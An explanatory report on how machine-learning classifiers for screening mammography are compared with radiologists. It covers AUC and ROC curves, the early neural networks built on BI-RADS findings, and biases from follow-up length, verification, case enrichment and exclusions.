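# Comparing machine-learning classifiers with radiologists on mammography: what AUC benchmarks can and cannot show about clinical reliability

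## Screening mammography and what a classifier adds to it

Screening mammography uses X-rays to examine the breasts of women who have no symptoms, so that cancer can be found early, when treatment works better. A radiologist or another trained reader looks at the images and decides whether the woman should come back for more tests. Since the 1990s, researchers have also built classifiers that score each case for how likely cancer is. To judge a classifier, they usually run it on mammograms that radiologists have also read and compare the two by AUC, a single number that measures how well scores rank cases with cancer above those without it. Whether the classifier is safe to use on patients also depends on what happens to a mammogram in a clinic.

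### One woman's path through screening

The NHS invites women in England for a mammogram every three years between the age of 50 and their 71st birthday. Under the official *Breast screening pathway requirements*, a mammographer takes two X-rays of each breast. One is normally from above and the other at an angle from the side, because a tumour hidden behind other tissue in one view may show in the other. Two readers then judge the images. If they find nothing suspicious, the woman gets a letter within two weeks and returns to routine screening.

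If they do find something, the service recalls her for more tests. It should offer her an appointment at an assessment clinic within three weeks of her screen. Staff there examine her, take further images and, if doubt remains, use a needle to remove a little tissue for a pathologist (a biopsy). Most recalled women do not have cancer and go back to being screened every three years.

Few women have cancer detected in any one screening round. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026) gives 19,291 cancers among 2.15 million women screened in 2024/25, or 9.0 per 1,000. Screening also misses some cancers. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. AuntMinnie's *Less isn't always more with breast screening recall rate*, a news report on earlier NHS data, gives rates of 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women detected at screening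 and another 3.1 per 1,000 in the interval. Some of the interval cancers will have been invisible or not yet present on the day of the X-ray.

An American woman has much the same X-rays, but her radiologist reports them in the terms of BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary and set of assessment categories of the American College of Radiology (ACR). The first version dates from 1992, and since 1999 US regulation has required a final BI-RADS category in every mammography report, as Kaplan and Aydemir (2026), in *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist’s Approach?*, recount. The vocabulary covers such things as the shape of a mass (oval, lobulated, round or irregular) and its margin, which may be sharp or may have lines radiating from it ("spiculated"). In the ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) most of the final categories carry a likelihood of cancer and a course of action:

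| BI-RADS category | Likelihood of cancer | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (negative) and 2 (benign) | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3 (probably benign) | Up to 2% | Follow-up at six months, or continued surveillance |
| 4 (suspicious) | Above 2% and below 95% | Biopsy |
| 5 (highly suggestive of malignancy) | 95% or more | Biopsy |

Category 0, "incomplete", is for a case that needs more images or a look at older ones, and it has no likelihood of cancer attached. A radiologist who recalls a woman from screening with a 0 has therefore made a decision without stating a probability, which matters when comparing radiologists with a program that produces probabilities.

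### One reader or two

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each screening mammogram. European programmes mostly use double reading with arbitration, in which two readers judge each case and a further reader or panel settles the cases that local rules send to arbitration. These rules vary even within one country. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) describes one NHS service that sends a case to arbitration when its two readers disagree, and another that does so whenever either reader wants a recall.

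A second reader modestly increases the number of cancers found. In the evidence review for the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019), double reading caught 83% of cancers and single reading 75%, a difference of about one cancer per 1,000 women. The effect on false alarms is less clear. Three accuracy studies, all using film, found slightly fewer false alarms with double reading. A partly overlapping set of four cohort studies found 443 more per 100,000 screens, but the margin of error included no difference. In July 2026 the European Commission still suggested double reading over single reading, as a conditional recommendation.

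A second reader can help because readers disagree, and more than their overall agreement rates suggest. In *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026) studied 401,682 English women screened from 2012 to 2014, whose mammograms two readers had judged independently. The readers agreed on 93.6% of women at their first screen and 97.2% of women who had attended before, but almost all of that agreement was on women neither reader wanted to recall. At least one reader wanted to recall 26,929 women, and both wanted to recall fewer than half of those (12,667). The readers also disagreed on 680 of the 6,856 women diagnosed with cancer at that screen, in the interval after it or at the next screen.

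Recall rates vary similarly among American radiologists. *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee, 2023) covered 84 radiologists who had each read at least 1,000 screens using tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that shows the breast in thin slices. The middle half of them recalled between 6.4% and 10.3% of women. Experts had set 5% to 12% as the acceptable range. In the later figures of the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Performance Measures*, which run to 2021 and cover 165 radiologists, 71.5% of radiologists were within the acceptable range for recall.

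Recall rates also vary between pairs of readers. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that the share of women recalled ranged from 1.4% to 7.9% across 81 pairings of eleven readers. Some pairs had read only about a hundred cases together, so part of that range is due to chance.

Policy explains some of the variation between countries. Ayer, Chen and Burnside (2013), in *Artificial Neural Networks in Mammography Interpretation and Diagnostic Decision Making*, cite a comparison in which American and British radiologists found cancers at the same rate, but American women had at least twice as many follow-up tests. The Dutch programme adopted a target recall rate of 2%. A claim that a classifier is "as good as a radiologist" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which radiologists and what instructions they had about recall.

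### Two kinds of classifier

Some classifiers estimate the probability of cancer from findings that a radiologist has recorded, such as an irregular mass with a spiculated margin, along with the woman's age and family history. Others work directly from the pixels of the mammogram, with no human description.

The two kinds of program test radiologists on different skills. One that works from recorded findings cannot detect a mass that the radiologist overlooked. If it outperforms the radiologist, it has weighed the findings better than the person who saw and recorded them. It also depends on a stable vocabulary. The 2025 edition of BI-RADS dropped the margin term "microlobulated" and merged "punctate" calcifications into "round", so a network trained on the older terms would need some translation. A program that works from the image has to find the cancer as well as assess it. The radiologist's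 oversights and wording do not affect it, but anything that changes the image can, including a new X-ray machine.

### Scores, thresholds and the AUC

The basic measures are all calculated from counts of who had cancer and who was recalled. Onega and colleagues counted 458,175 tomosynthesis screens. The table below shows their counts scaled down to 1,000 women, treating each screen as a different woman. Some counts are fractions because of the scaling.

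| Per 1,000 women | Cancer within 12 months | No cancer within 12 months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 5.8 | 77.6 | 83.4 |
| Not recalled | 0.8 | 915.8 | 916.6 |
| Total | 6.6 | 993.4 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the reader or model flags, here 5.8 out of 6.6, or 87.4% on the unrounded counts. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader or model does not flag, here 915.8 out of 993.4, or 92.2%. Both are needed because the overall percentage of correct answers can be high even when every cancer is missed. A program that never flagged anyone would be right about 993 women in 1,000. Even with a specificity above 90%, only about 7% of the recalled women had cancer, because a small error rate among the many healthy women produces far more false alarms than there are cancers.

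These sensitivity figures also depend on the length of follow-up. The American figure counts only cancers found within 12 months of screening. The NHS figures above, with 8.1 cancers found at screening and 3.1 in the following three years, would put sensitivity at about 72%. This does not mean British readers are worse, because longer follow-up gives more cancers time to surface and count as misses.

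A classifier produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold, also called an operating point, above which a case is flagged. Each threshold gives one pair of sensitivity and specificity values. Radiologists have thresholds too. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms and put each into a BI-RADS category. When category 3 ("probably benign") was counted as a positive result, their average sensitivity was 84% and their specificity 64%. When it was counted as negative, the same readings gave a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 84%.

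The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (the share of women without cancer who get flagged, or 1 minus specificity) at every threshold. A strict threshold gives a point near the bottom left, with few false alarms and few cancers found. Loosening the threshold moves the point up and to the right, as the classifier finds more cancers but raises more false alarms.

The AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen cancer case scores higher than a randomly chosen case without cancer, with ties counted as half. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC of 0.90 means that the cancer case would score higher in about 90% of such pairs. This ability to rank is called discrimination. Comparing classifiers with radiologists by area is complicated because a classifier's scores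 produce a full curve, while a radiologist who only decides whether to recall a patient produces a single point.

### Three ways to compare a model with radiologists

The easiest comparison to run uses the original clinical reads. Researchers run the model on stored mammograms and compare its results with the readers' decisions at the time, using later diagnoses to establish who had cancer. Xi and Golden, who both work at Google, describe an evaluation that compared the company's system with the first NHS reader of each case, across 115,973 women at five screening services. Such studies can be very large, and they use decisions that readers made under ordinary working pressure. Their weakness is that women whom the readers recalled had further tests, while women whom only the model would have recalled did not. If the model was right about one of these women, researchers can confirm it only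 when her cancer is found later.

In a reader study, radiologists read a chosen set of cases for research, and their readings don't affect care. The set is nearly always enriched, meaning that it has a much higher share of cancers than real screening. About 15% of the readings by the 28 radiologists were of women with cancer, or some 30 women out of 200. At the American rate in the table, finding that many would take around 4,500 ordinary screens. Enrichment makes the study affordable and lets every radiologist read the same cases, but people may read differently in a laboratory than at work. The Dutch 2% recall target came from such a study, which predicted 4.52 cancers per 1,000 screens. When the screening programme ran at about that recall rate in 2011, it found 6.3 per 1,000. *Evaluation of reader performance during interpretation of breast cancer screening* gives the laboratory setting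 as a possible reason, though the programme had also switched from film to digital images by then.

The third design runs the model in live screening, on new mammograms as they arrive. The model can run without influencing the women's care, as Google's system did on 9,266 cases at 12 London sites. That study tested the technical set-up and measured the recall rate the model would have produced. In other studies, the model's output helps decide which women are called back for tests. If women in such a study are randomly assigned to screening with or without the model, the study is a randomised trial and can measure how the model affects them.

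### What clinical reliability means

In this report, "clinical reliability" means that a classifier used to support decisions about patients meets five requirements. It must rank women with cancer above women without it. Its probabilities must be calibrated, meaning that about five in every hundred women given a 5% chance of cancer have it. Its recall rate must stay similar across clinics and X-ray machines, since a threshold that recalls 4% of women at one site and 9% at another would overwhelm the second site's assessment clinic. The people who use its output must make good decisions with it, because a correct flag doesn't help a woman if the arbitration panel overrules it. Finally, outcomes for women must be equal or better, with no increase in missed cancers, needless biopsies or, in the long run, deaths.

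The AUC directly measures only the ranking on that list. If a programmer halves every score from a well-calibrated classifier, the order of the women doesn't change, so the AUC stays the same. But every probability is now half what it should be, and a clinic that keeps its old threshold will recall fewer women and miss cancers it used to find.

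## Early neural networks that used radiologists' findings

Many early neural networks for mammography scored the findings a radiologist had recorded, not the image itself. In 2010 a group at the University of Wisconsin reported that such a network had a higher AUC than radiologists on 62,219 findings. Earlier studies of this kind were much smaller, and some included only women who had already been referred for a biopsy or to a surgeon because of their mammograms.

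### Networks for women already facing a biopsy

Baker, Kornguth and colleagues (1995), in *Breast cancer*, built a network with 18 inputs, ten of them BI-RADS descriptors of the lesion and eight from the woman's medical history. Because they had only 206 lesions, 73 of them malignant, they trained the network on all but one lesion, scored the one left out, and repeated this until every lesion had a score. At a sensitivity of 95%, the network's specificity was 62% and the radiologists' was 30%.

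The practical gain would have been fewer biopsies. Cancer turned up in 35% of the biopsies these women had. At one threshold the network would have raised that to 61% and still flagged all 73 cancers, which works out at about 120 biopsies instead of 206. (A threshold that loses none of 73 known cancers may still lose some of the next 73.)

The AUCs were much closer, at 0.89 for the network and 0.85 for the radiologists, and the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.29). The study therefore found a large difference at one sensitivity but no clear difference in AUC. The AUC covers every threshold, including many that would miss too many cancers for anyone to use them in deciding on a biopsy.

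*Use of an artificial neural network to quantitate risk of malignancy* (Orr, 2001) followed 1,288 patients referred to a surgeon for abnormal mammograms, 185 of whom had cancer. Orr trained a network on the first 490 patients and tested it on the later ones. Its AUC was 0.89, against 0.86 for the surgeon's clinical impression (P = 0.004). The comparison was with a surgeon, though it sometimes appears alongside comparisons with radiologists. Of the 708 cases the surgeon had judged benign, 13 were cancer. Using the network would have led to a biopsy recommendation for 11 of those 13.

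Orr also sorted patients into four risk groups by the network's output. Cancer was present in 0.5% of the lowest-risk group and 47% of the highest. These figures probably overstate the network's performance, because the groups together contain all 185 cancers and so must include patients from the training set.

### The Wisconsin study

The Wisconsin group used consecutive examinations, whether or not anyone had suspected cancer. Ayer, Alagoz and Burnside's *Why May Neural Network-based CADx Models Fail in Clinical Translation?* (2010) reports 48,744 examinations of 18,270 patients from April 1999 to February 2004. According to AuntMinnie's *Outcomes data add accuracy to mammography interpretations*, a 2009 news report on the same data, all the examinations came from one breast centre in Milwaukee. The researchers matched the 62,219 findings with the state cancer registry, which identified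 510 as malignant, and the other 61,709 were benign or negative.

For each finding, the network received three sorts of information: the radiologist's description of it, facts about the woman such as her age, and the BI-RADS category that the radiologist had chosen. A network of this type needs all of that as numbers, so a spiculated margin might become a 1 and its absence a 0. The numbers then pass through a "hidden" layer of nodes, 1,000 of them in this case. Each node multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and puts the sum through a curved function:

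*h* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

Here the *x*'s are the inputs, the *w*'s are the node's weights and *b* is a constant. An output node combines the 1,000 values of *h* in a similar way to produce a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the finding is malignant. Training repeatedly compares this number with the outcome recorded in the registry and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

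A network with a thousand hidden nodes is large for a dataset with 510 cancers and can overfit, meaning that it fits chance patterns in its training data and then does badly on new cases. Ayer, Alagoz and colleagues (2009), in *Discrimination and Calibration of Artificial Neural Networks in Mammographic Diagnosis*, chose this size deliberately, citing evidence that large networks do better on unseen cases. They set aside some findings as a validation set to guard against overfitting. Researchers usually stop training when the error on such a set no longer falls.

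They tested the network by ten-fold cross-validation. This means dividing the data into ten parts, training on nine, scoring the tenth, and rotating until each part has had its turn. Every finding then has a score from a network trained without it. (All the findings from one woman need to go into the same part, or the test is partly on a woman from the training data.)

The radiologists had given categories, not probabilities, so their ROC curve had to come from the categories. Ranking the categories by suspicion makes each step a possible threshold. Flagging only category 5 gives the strictest point, flagging 4 and 5 gives the next, and so on down to category 2. Category 0 has no likelihood attached, but its natural place is between 3 and 4, since the woman needs more images but nobody has yet proposed a biopsy. The six categories give five points between the two corners of the plot, and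 the radiologists' AUC is the area under the line joining the points and corners.

The network's AUC was 0.965 and the radiologists' was 0.939 (P < 0.001). The network's probabilities also passed a Hosmer–Lemeshow test of calibration. Ayer and colleagues report in their 2013 review that, at a sensitivity of 85%, specificity was 94.5% for the network and 88.2% for the radiologists. Across 61,709 benign or negative findings, the network would produce about 3,900 fewer false positives.

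### How the network could outscore the radiologists

The network's inputs included the BI-RADS category, which is the radiologist's own assessment. A network that only copied this category would have had an AUC of about 0.939, the same as the radiologists. To score higher, the network needed only some useful information from the other inputs.

If a radiologist puts two women in category 0 and only one has cancer, the two are tied on the radiologists' curve, which counts as half a correct ranking. If the woman with cancer is 70 and has an irregular mass, while the other is 45 and has an oval one, a network that uses age and shape can rank them correctly and get full credit. The radiologist may well have found the woman with cancer more worrying too, but could not record that difference within a single category. Some of the gap between 0.939 and 0.965 may therefore come from the radiologists'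 coarse scale, though it is hard to say how much.

The gap doesn't seem to depend much on the model being a neural network. *Probabilistic computer model developed from clinical data in national mammography database format* (Burnside, Davis and colleagues, 2009) applied a Bayesian network to the same data. A Bayesian network stores probabilities, such as how often malignant and benign masses have spiculated margins, and combines them by the rules of probability to estimate the chance of cancer. This network's AUC was 0.960, its sensitivity was 90.0% against the radiologists' 85.3%, and its specificity was 93.0% against their 88.1%.

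The group also fitted a logistic regression, a simpler model that adds up one weight for each input:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

where *p* is the probability of cancer. In its basic form, an irregular shape adds the same amount whatever else is true of the woman, whereas a hidden layer lets the effect of one input depend on the others. That flexibility may have helped Orr's network, since a logistic regression on the same patients only equalled the surgeon's 0.86. In the Wisconsin regression, hormone use and family history added no significant predictive ability, as Imaging Technology News reported. Age seems to be more useful. In a 1999 study of 500 lesions by the Duke group, which Ayer and colleagues summarise, adding age to the BI-RADS descriptors raised the AUC from 0.84 to 0.86, and adding the rest of the woman's history brought it to 0.87.

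All of these AUCs depend heavily on which women are in the study:

| Study | Cases | Share malignant | Model's AUC | Human AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues, neural network | 206 lesions sent for biopsy | 35% | 0.89 | 0.85 (radiologists) |
| Orr, neural network | 1,288 referrals to a surgeon | 14% | 0.89 | 0.86 (surgeon) |
| Burnside and colleagues, Bayesian network | 62,219 consecutive findings | 0.8% | 0.960 | 0.939 (radiologists) |
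| Ayer and colleagues, neural network | 62,219 consecutive findings | 0.8% | 0.965 | 0.939 (radiologists) |

The Milwaukee radiologists scored far higher than those in Baker's study, but they weren't necessarily better at reading mammograms. The Milwaukee cases included many ordinary negative mammograms, which are easy to rank below a cancer, while Baker's included only lesions suspicious enough to biopsy. For the same reason, the model's AUC of 0.965 can't be fairly compared with an earlier network's 0.89.

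The Milwaukee data mixed screening examinations with diagnostic ones, which investigate a symptom or an earlier abnormal result, so the AUC of 0.939 does not measure performance in screening alone. The radiologists called 18.5% of the mammograms abnormal, well above the 5% to 12% that American experts consider acceptable for recall from screening.

### Weighing findings and reading images

If a radiologist misses a small mass, a network that works from the record gives the woman a score much like those of other women her age with clear mammograms. The Bayesian network's higher sensitivity means it detected about 24 more of the 510 cancers than the radiologists did. These additional cancers could only be in women whose recorded findings or history pointed to cancer more strongly than the category the radiologist assigned.

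The network's output also reflects mistakes in the radiologist's description. If a radiologist records a spiculated margin as smooth, the network gives the mass a lower score than it should. Missing findings can reduce accuracy as much as wrong ones. Ayer and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AUC of a network trained on complete records fell from 0.94 to 0.84 when 10% of the test data was missing and the researchers filled the gaps with zeros. Better ways of filling the gaps kept performance reasonable with up to about 30% missing.

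The Wisconsin network's score starts from the first radiologist's record, so the network and that radiologist will often be wrong about the same woman. The network was therefore not an independent reader, unlike a second radiologist who looks at the images afresh.

Networks that worked from pixels in the 1990s had much narrower tasks. One from 1994 judged whether small squares of a mammogram, 55 pixels on each side, contained clusters of tiny calcium deposits, which can be a sign of cancer. Its AUC of 0.91 measured how well it detected these clusters, not how well it identified women with cancer.

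A 1996 system still needed radiologists to mark each cluster of calcifications, but software then measured eight features of its shape, and a neural network used these to judge whether it was malignant. The radiologists' wording therefore no longer affected the score. The network correctly identified all 40 malignant cases and 82% of the 67 benign ones, significantly better than five radiologists working without it.

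### Evidence from one practice

Cross-validation guards against testing a network on its own training cases. But it doesn't measure how well the network would do at another hospital, because all ten parts of the data come from the same place, with the same radiologists and similar equipment and patients.

Lo, Markey and colleagues (2002), in *Cross-institutional evaluation of BI-RADS predictive model for mammographic diagnosis of breast cancer*, developed a network on 500 biopsied lesions from Duke and then tested it on 1,000 similar lesions from the University of Pennsylvania. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.79, sensitivity from 98% to 96%, and specificity from 36% to 28%. When they retrained the network on the Pennsylvania cases, the AUC reached only 0.83, so part of the drop probably came from harder cases. The fall of 0.07 is more than twice the 0.026 by which the Wisconsin network beat the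 radiologists. A similar fall in a new clinic could eliminate that network's advantage, unless the radiologists there also found the cases harder.

Differences in how individual radiologists use the vocabulary may be less of a problem. Kahn, McCarthy and Burnside (2005), in *Do Computer-aided Diagnosis Systems in Mammography Need to Be Trained to Individual Observers?*, studied 48,215 examinations by six radiologists at one institution. A Bayesian network trained on data from all six had an AUC of 0.975, and separate models for each radiologist reached 0.978, which was not significantly different. Before training on local data, when its probabilities came from the literature and expert opinion, the model had an AUC of 0.923. Training on the practice's own records therefore improved the model much more than fitting it to each radiologist did. But the six worked together, so they may have described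 findings more similarly than radiologists at different institutions would.

One of the six radiologists read 21,917 of the examinations (45%). The period (58 months) and the number of examinations suggest that these were nearly all the same mammograms as in the later Wisconsin studies. If so, the AUC of 0.939 reported for "the radiologists" reflects a small group in which one person did almost half the reading.

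### The case for an aid to biopsy decisions

These objections matter little for the tool's intended use, which was to assist radiologists. The radiologist would find and describe the abnormality, the model would estimate the probability of cancer, and the radiologist would use that estimate in deciding on recall or biopsy. Elizabeth Burnside, the radiologist who led the work, argued that there are too many combinations of findings and risk factors for a person to weigh reliably without a computer. The potential benefit was large, since Ayer and colleagues cite a figure of only about 20% for the share of American women having a biopsy who turned out to have cancer. Radiologists in general practice, who see fewer cancers than specialists, might benefit most from a model built on tens of thousands of past cases.

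A probability is also more useful for this decision than a yes or no. BI-RADS category 4 includes both women with a 3% chance of cancer and women with an 80% chance, who might reasonably choose differently.

The Wisconsin researchers, however, used old reports to calculate what would have happened if the model's score had decided each case. No radiologist saw a score before making a decision. In practice, a radiologist might order a biopsy despite a correct low score, or trust an incorrect one and send a woman with cancer home. The Bayesian network took less than a second per patient, but someone had to enter the data into a separate database, which Burnside and her colleague David Page told AuntMinnie would disrupt a radiologist's work. They planned to build the model into the reporting software and then test it on new patients at several institutions.

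Researchers have since applied newer methods to the same idea. *A deep learning decision support tool*, from 2023, evaluates iBRISK, a program that estimates risk from clinical factors and mammographic descriptors. Its developers trained it on 9,700 patient records from one institution, then tested it on women with category 4 lesions at three institutions in Texas.

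## Choosing the cases, the readers and the reference standard

The AUCs of the early networks depended heavily on which women were in the study. Before computing any score, researchers choose the women and decide what evidence shows that a woman had cancer, how long to wait for it, and which radiologists to compare with the model. These choices can reverse the result of a comparison even when every reading stays the same.

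### How long to wait for cancers to appear

The reference standard is the evidence a study uses to decide who had cancer. For women with cancer, it is normally a pathologist's report on tissue from a biopsy or operation, which researchers find in hospital records or through a cancer registry. Most women without cancer never have a biopsy, so the evidence for them is that no cancer was diagnosed over the following months or years, and sometimes that their next mammogram was normal.

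The length of follow-up determines which cancers count. Suppose the readers in a screening programme find 60 cancers, another 20 appear as interval cancers, and the next round of screening finds 90 more. A model then scores the original mammograms and flags 54 of the first 60 cancers, 5 of the 20 interval cancers and 23 of the 90 found at the next round.

| Cancers that count | Number | Original readers' sensitivity | Model's sensitivity |
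|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 60 | 60 of 60 (100%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| Also interval cancers | 80 | 60 of 80 (75%) | 59 of 80 (74%) |
| Also cancers found at the next round | 170 | 60 of 170 (35%) | 82 of 170 (48%) |

The readers' sensitivity is 100% by definition, because only the cancers they found are counted. The model can at best match them. When cancers found at the next screening round are also counted, the readers' sensitivity drops to 35% and the model's is much higher.

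Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues (2023), in *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, found much the same pattern in 249,402 Danish screenings. They set an AI system's threshold so that its specificity matched that of the first of the two readers. The first reader flagged 84.9% of the cancers found at screening, and the AI flagged 78.4%. When two years of interval cancers were included, the first reader flagged 63.5% and the AI 62.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When cancers from the next round and later years were also included, the AI flagged clearly more than the first reader, 35.1% compared with 31.5%.

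Sensitivities from different studies are hard to compare because the studies follow women for different lengths of time. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports an NHS evaluation of Google's system with 39 months of follow-up. The evaluation included 876 cancers found at screening, 336 interval cancers and 789 found at the next round. The system's sensitivity was 91.3% for the cancers found at screening and 54.1% for all three groups combined. Many studies stop much earlier. Of six that the review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence* compares, two counted only cancers found at screening, one followed women for 12 months and three for 24 months.

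### Whether later cancers were there to be found

The argument for long follow-up is that the model and the readers had the same images and the same chance to find any cancer in them. Cushnan, Young and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool*, call this a fair test, provided cancers found at screening, interval cancers and next-round cancers occur in the same proportions as in real screening. Too many interval or next-round cancers favour the model, and too many cancers found at screening favour the readers. The study's sample of 26,000 women had 253 cancers found at screening, 84 interval cancers and 189 next-round cancers.

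The objection is that many of the later cancers weren't visible at screening. Radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw no abnormality in 82 cases, as Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) report in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, reviewers judged 19 of 46 interval cancers to be true negatives, even though they knew every woman had later had cancer. So a sensitivity of 35% over a whole screening round doesn't mean the readers overlooked two-thirds of the cancers they could have seen.

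A model may flag such a woman because of signs that people can't see, but it may also flag her by luck. One check is whether it marked the right place. Google's system flagged a quarter of the interval cancers. It marked the correct breast in 88% of those cases, but the cancer itself in only 58%. A mark in the wrong place could lead the assessment clinic to examine healthy tissue and then reassure the woman. Counting a detection only when the location is right is a stricter and more useful test, but researchers can't always apply it. The company whose tool Cushnan and colleagues evaluated chose not to supply locations. In the NHS data, human readers had not marked their findings digitally, so Kelly and colleagues could not score the readers this way.

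The best available reference standard for a retrospective study is follow-up through the whole next screening round, with diagnoses from a complete registry. Local records often lack interval cancers, which makes the original readers look better than they were. Kelly and colleagues corrected for this by adding known interval cancers at random until each service's interval cancer rate matched its officially reported rate.

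Long follow-up also loses women who never return for screening. In the same study, the researchers replaced women under 67 who had no later screen or cancer diagnosis with similar women who had one. They acknowledge that this may have removed some women whose circumstances make it hard to attend, and for whom the model's accuracy remains less certain.

### Verification bias

The length of follow-up also affects the count of false alarms. In the invented example, the model flagged 23 women whose cancers were found only at the next screening round. If follow-up ends before that round, all 23 count as false alarms.

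This is a form of verification bias. In its usual form, doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients who test positive on the test under study, which distorts that test's apparent accuracy. In a retrospective mammography study, the radiologists' decisions determined who had a biopsy, so a cancer that only the model flagged counts as a false alarm unless it is diagnosed before follow-up ends.

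This generally favours the radiologists, especially for slow-growing cancers. Some cancers would never cause symptoms in a woman's lifetime. When a radiologist finds one, it counts as a correct recall, although treating it may do the woman more harm than good. If only a model flags the same cancer, the finding may never be counted as correct. Freeman, Geppert and colleagues (2021) add in *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* that short follow-up can make sensitivity look too high, because cancers that everyone missed may not have appeared yet.

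Statisticians have ways to correct for missing biopsies. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) describes several, starting with the method of Begg and Greenes. Suppose a test flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Doctors verify 80 of the flagged patients and find 40 cancers, but they verify only 90 of the other 900 and find one. Among verified patients, the test's sensitivity is 40 out of 41, or 98%, and its specificity is 69%.

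The correction applies the cancer rate among verified patients to everyone with the same test result. Half of the verified patients with a positive result had cancer, so the 100 positives should include 50 cancers. One in 90 of the verified negatives had it, so the 900 negatives should include 10. The corrected sensitivity is 50 out of 60, or 83%, and the specificity rises to 95%.

The method assumes that, among patients with the same test result and the same recorded characteristics, those who had the definitive test were no more likely to have cancer than those who didn't. The assumption fails when doctors choose patients for that test because of a suspicion that isn't in the records.

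In mammography studies, none of the women whom only the model flagged had a biopsy as a result of that screen, so there is no observed cancer rate to apply to them. Using the rate from women whom both the model and the radiologists flagged would probably overestimate their cancers, because a radiologist had looked at their images and seen nothing worrying. Some methods don't assume equal rates, but they require knowing how much more often doctors verify patients who have the disease than patients who don't. This is rarely known, so these methods may give a wide range of estimates.

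Longer follow-up helps, though Kühl and colleagues say it only partly solves the problem. A cancer diagnosed three years later may not have existed on the day of the mammogram. A prospective study that recalls every woman flagged by either the model or a radiologist is a better remedy. It still does not check the women whom neither flagged, and it subjects some healthy women to extra tests because of an unproven model.

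### Adding cancers to the test set

Freeman and colleagues reviewed 12 studies. In the four that selected women consecutively or at random, between 0.64% and 1.1% of the women had cancer. In the others, which used test sets enriched with cancers, between 7.4% and 73.8% did.

In theory, enrichment doesn't affect the AUC. Drawing ten times as many cancers at random from the same population gives ten times as many pairs of cases to compare, but it doesn't change the expected share that the model ranks correctly. Sensitivity and specificity don't change either, but the share of flagged women who have cancer does. It was about 7% for the American tomosynthesis readers, and with the same sensitivity and specificity it would be 83% in a test set where 30% of the women had cancer.

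In practice, the added cancers are often not a random draw. If the cases without cancer stay the same, the overall AUC is an average of the AUCs for each kind of cancer, weighted by how common each kind is in the test set:

AUC = *p*₁AUC₁ + *p*₂AUC₂ + …

where *p*₁ is the share of cancers that are of the first kind, and so on. Say that a model has an AUC of 0.97 for cancers found at screening and 0.70 for those found later. (For interval cancers, Castelo Branco, Franco and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in mammography*, give a range of 0.67 to 0.74.) With only the 60 cancers found at screening, the model's AUC is 0.97. Adding the 20 interval cancers lowers it to 0.90, and adding the 90 from the next round lowers it to 0.80.

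Researchers sometimes choose cases for their difficulty. In two of the studies that Freeman and colleagues reviewed, a radiologist removed images with obvious signs of cancer. The set with 73.8% cancers contained only normal mammograms and cancers that radiologists had originally missed. Such a set may be useful for testing whether software can help with difficult cases, but it can't measure how radiologists and software compare in general, because only human errors determined which cancers were included.

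The choice of women without cancer matters too, as with Baker's biopsy cases and the Milwaukee mammograms. If the cancers come from one hospital and the normal cases from another, a model may also learn to distinguish the hospitals' X-ray machines.

AUCs can vary widely even when the software stays the same. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025) ran one commercial system on six enriched sets from different European institutions, in which 14% to 30% of cases were cancers. Its AUC ranged from 0.847 to 0.946. The sets were small, so some of this variation is chance, but the range is nearly four times the AUC gap between the Wisconsin network and its radiologists.

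Consecutive cases avoid most of these problems, but studies that use them need many women to obtain a few cancers. Cushnan and colleagues used their representative sample for the main comparison and a separate set of 2,052 screens, all from women with cancer, to study different types of cancer. Even large samples can include too few cancers in particular groups of women. The NHS evaluation of Google's system included only 21 cancers among women of mixed ethnicity, and Kelly and colleagues estimate that a reliable comparison needs about 150 to 200 per group.

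### Women left out, and women the model has already seen

Many AI systems accept only a standard set of four images. Kühl and colleagues excluded 8.3% of Danish screenings for reasons including missing follow-up, poor images and formats the software couldn't read. The NHS evaluation excluded 7.2% of women, including those with breast implants or extra views.

Radiologists have to read most of these mammograms anyway. Leaving them out favours the model, because the comparison ignores cases it can't handle. Cushnan and colleagues recommend including every type of case and reporting how many the software rejects. A clinic can then plan for people to read the rejected cases.

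Software may also accept an unusual case and do badly on it, even if its average result is good. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* covers women who had had breast surgery or had biopsy clips. The tool marked the correct place in only 3 of 18 interval cancers. Radiologists had missed all 18 at screening, so this doesn't show that they would do better than the tool.

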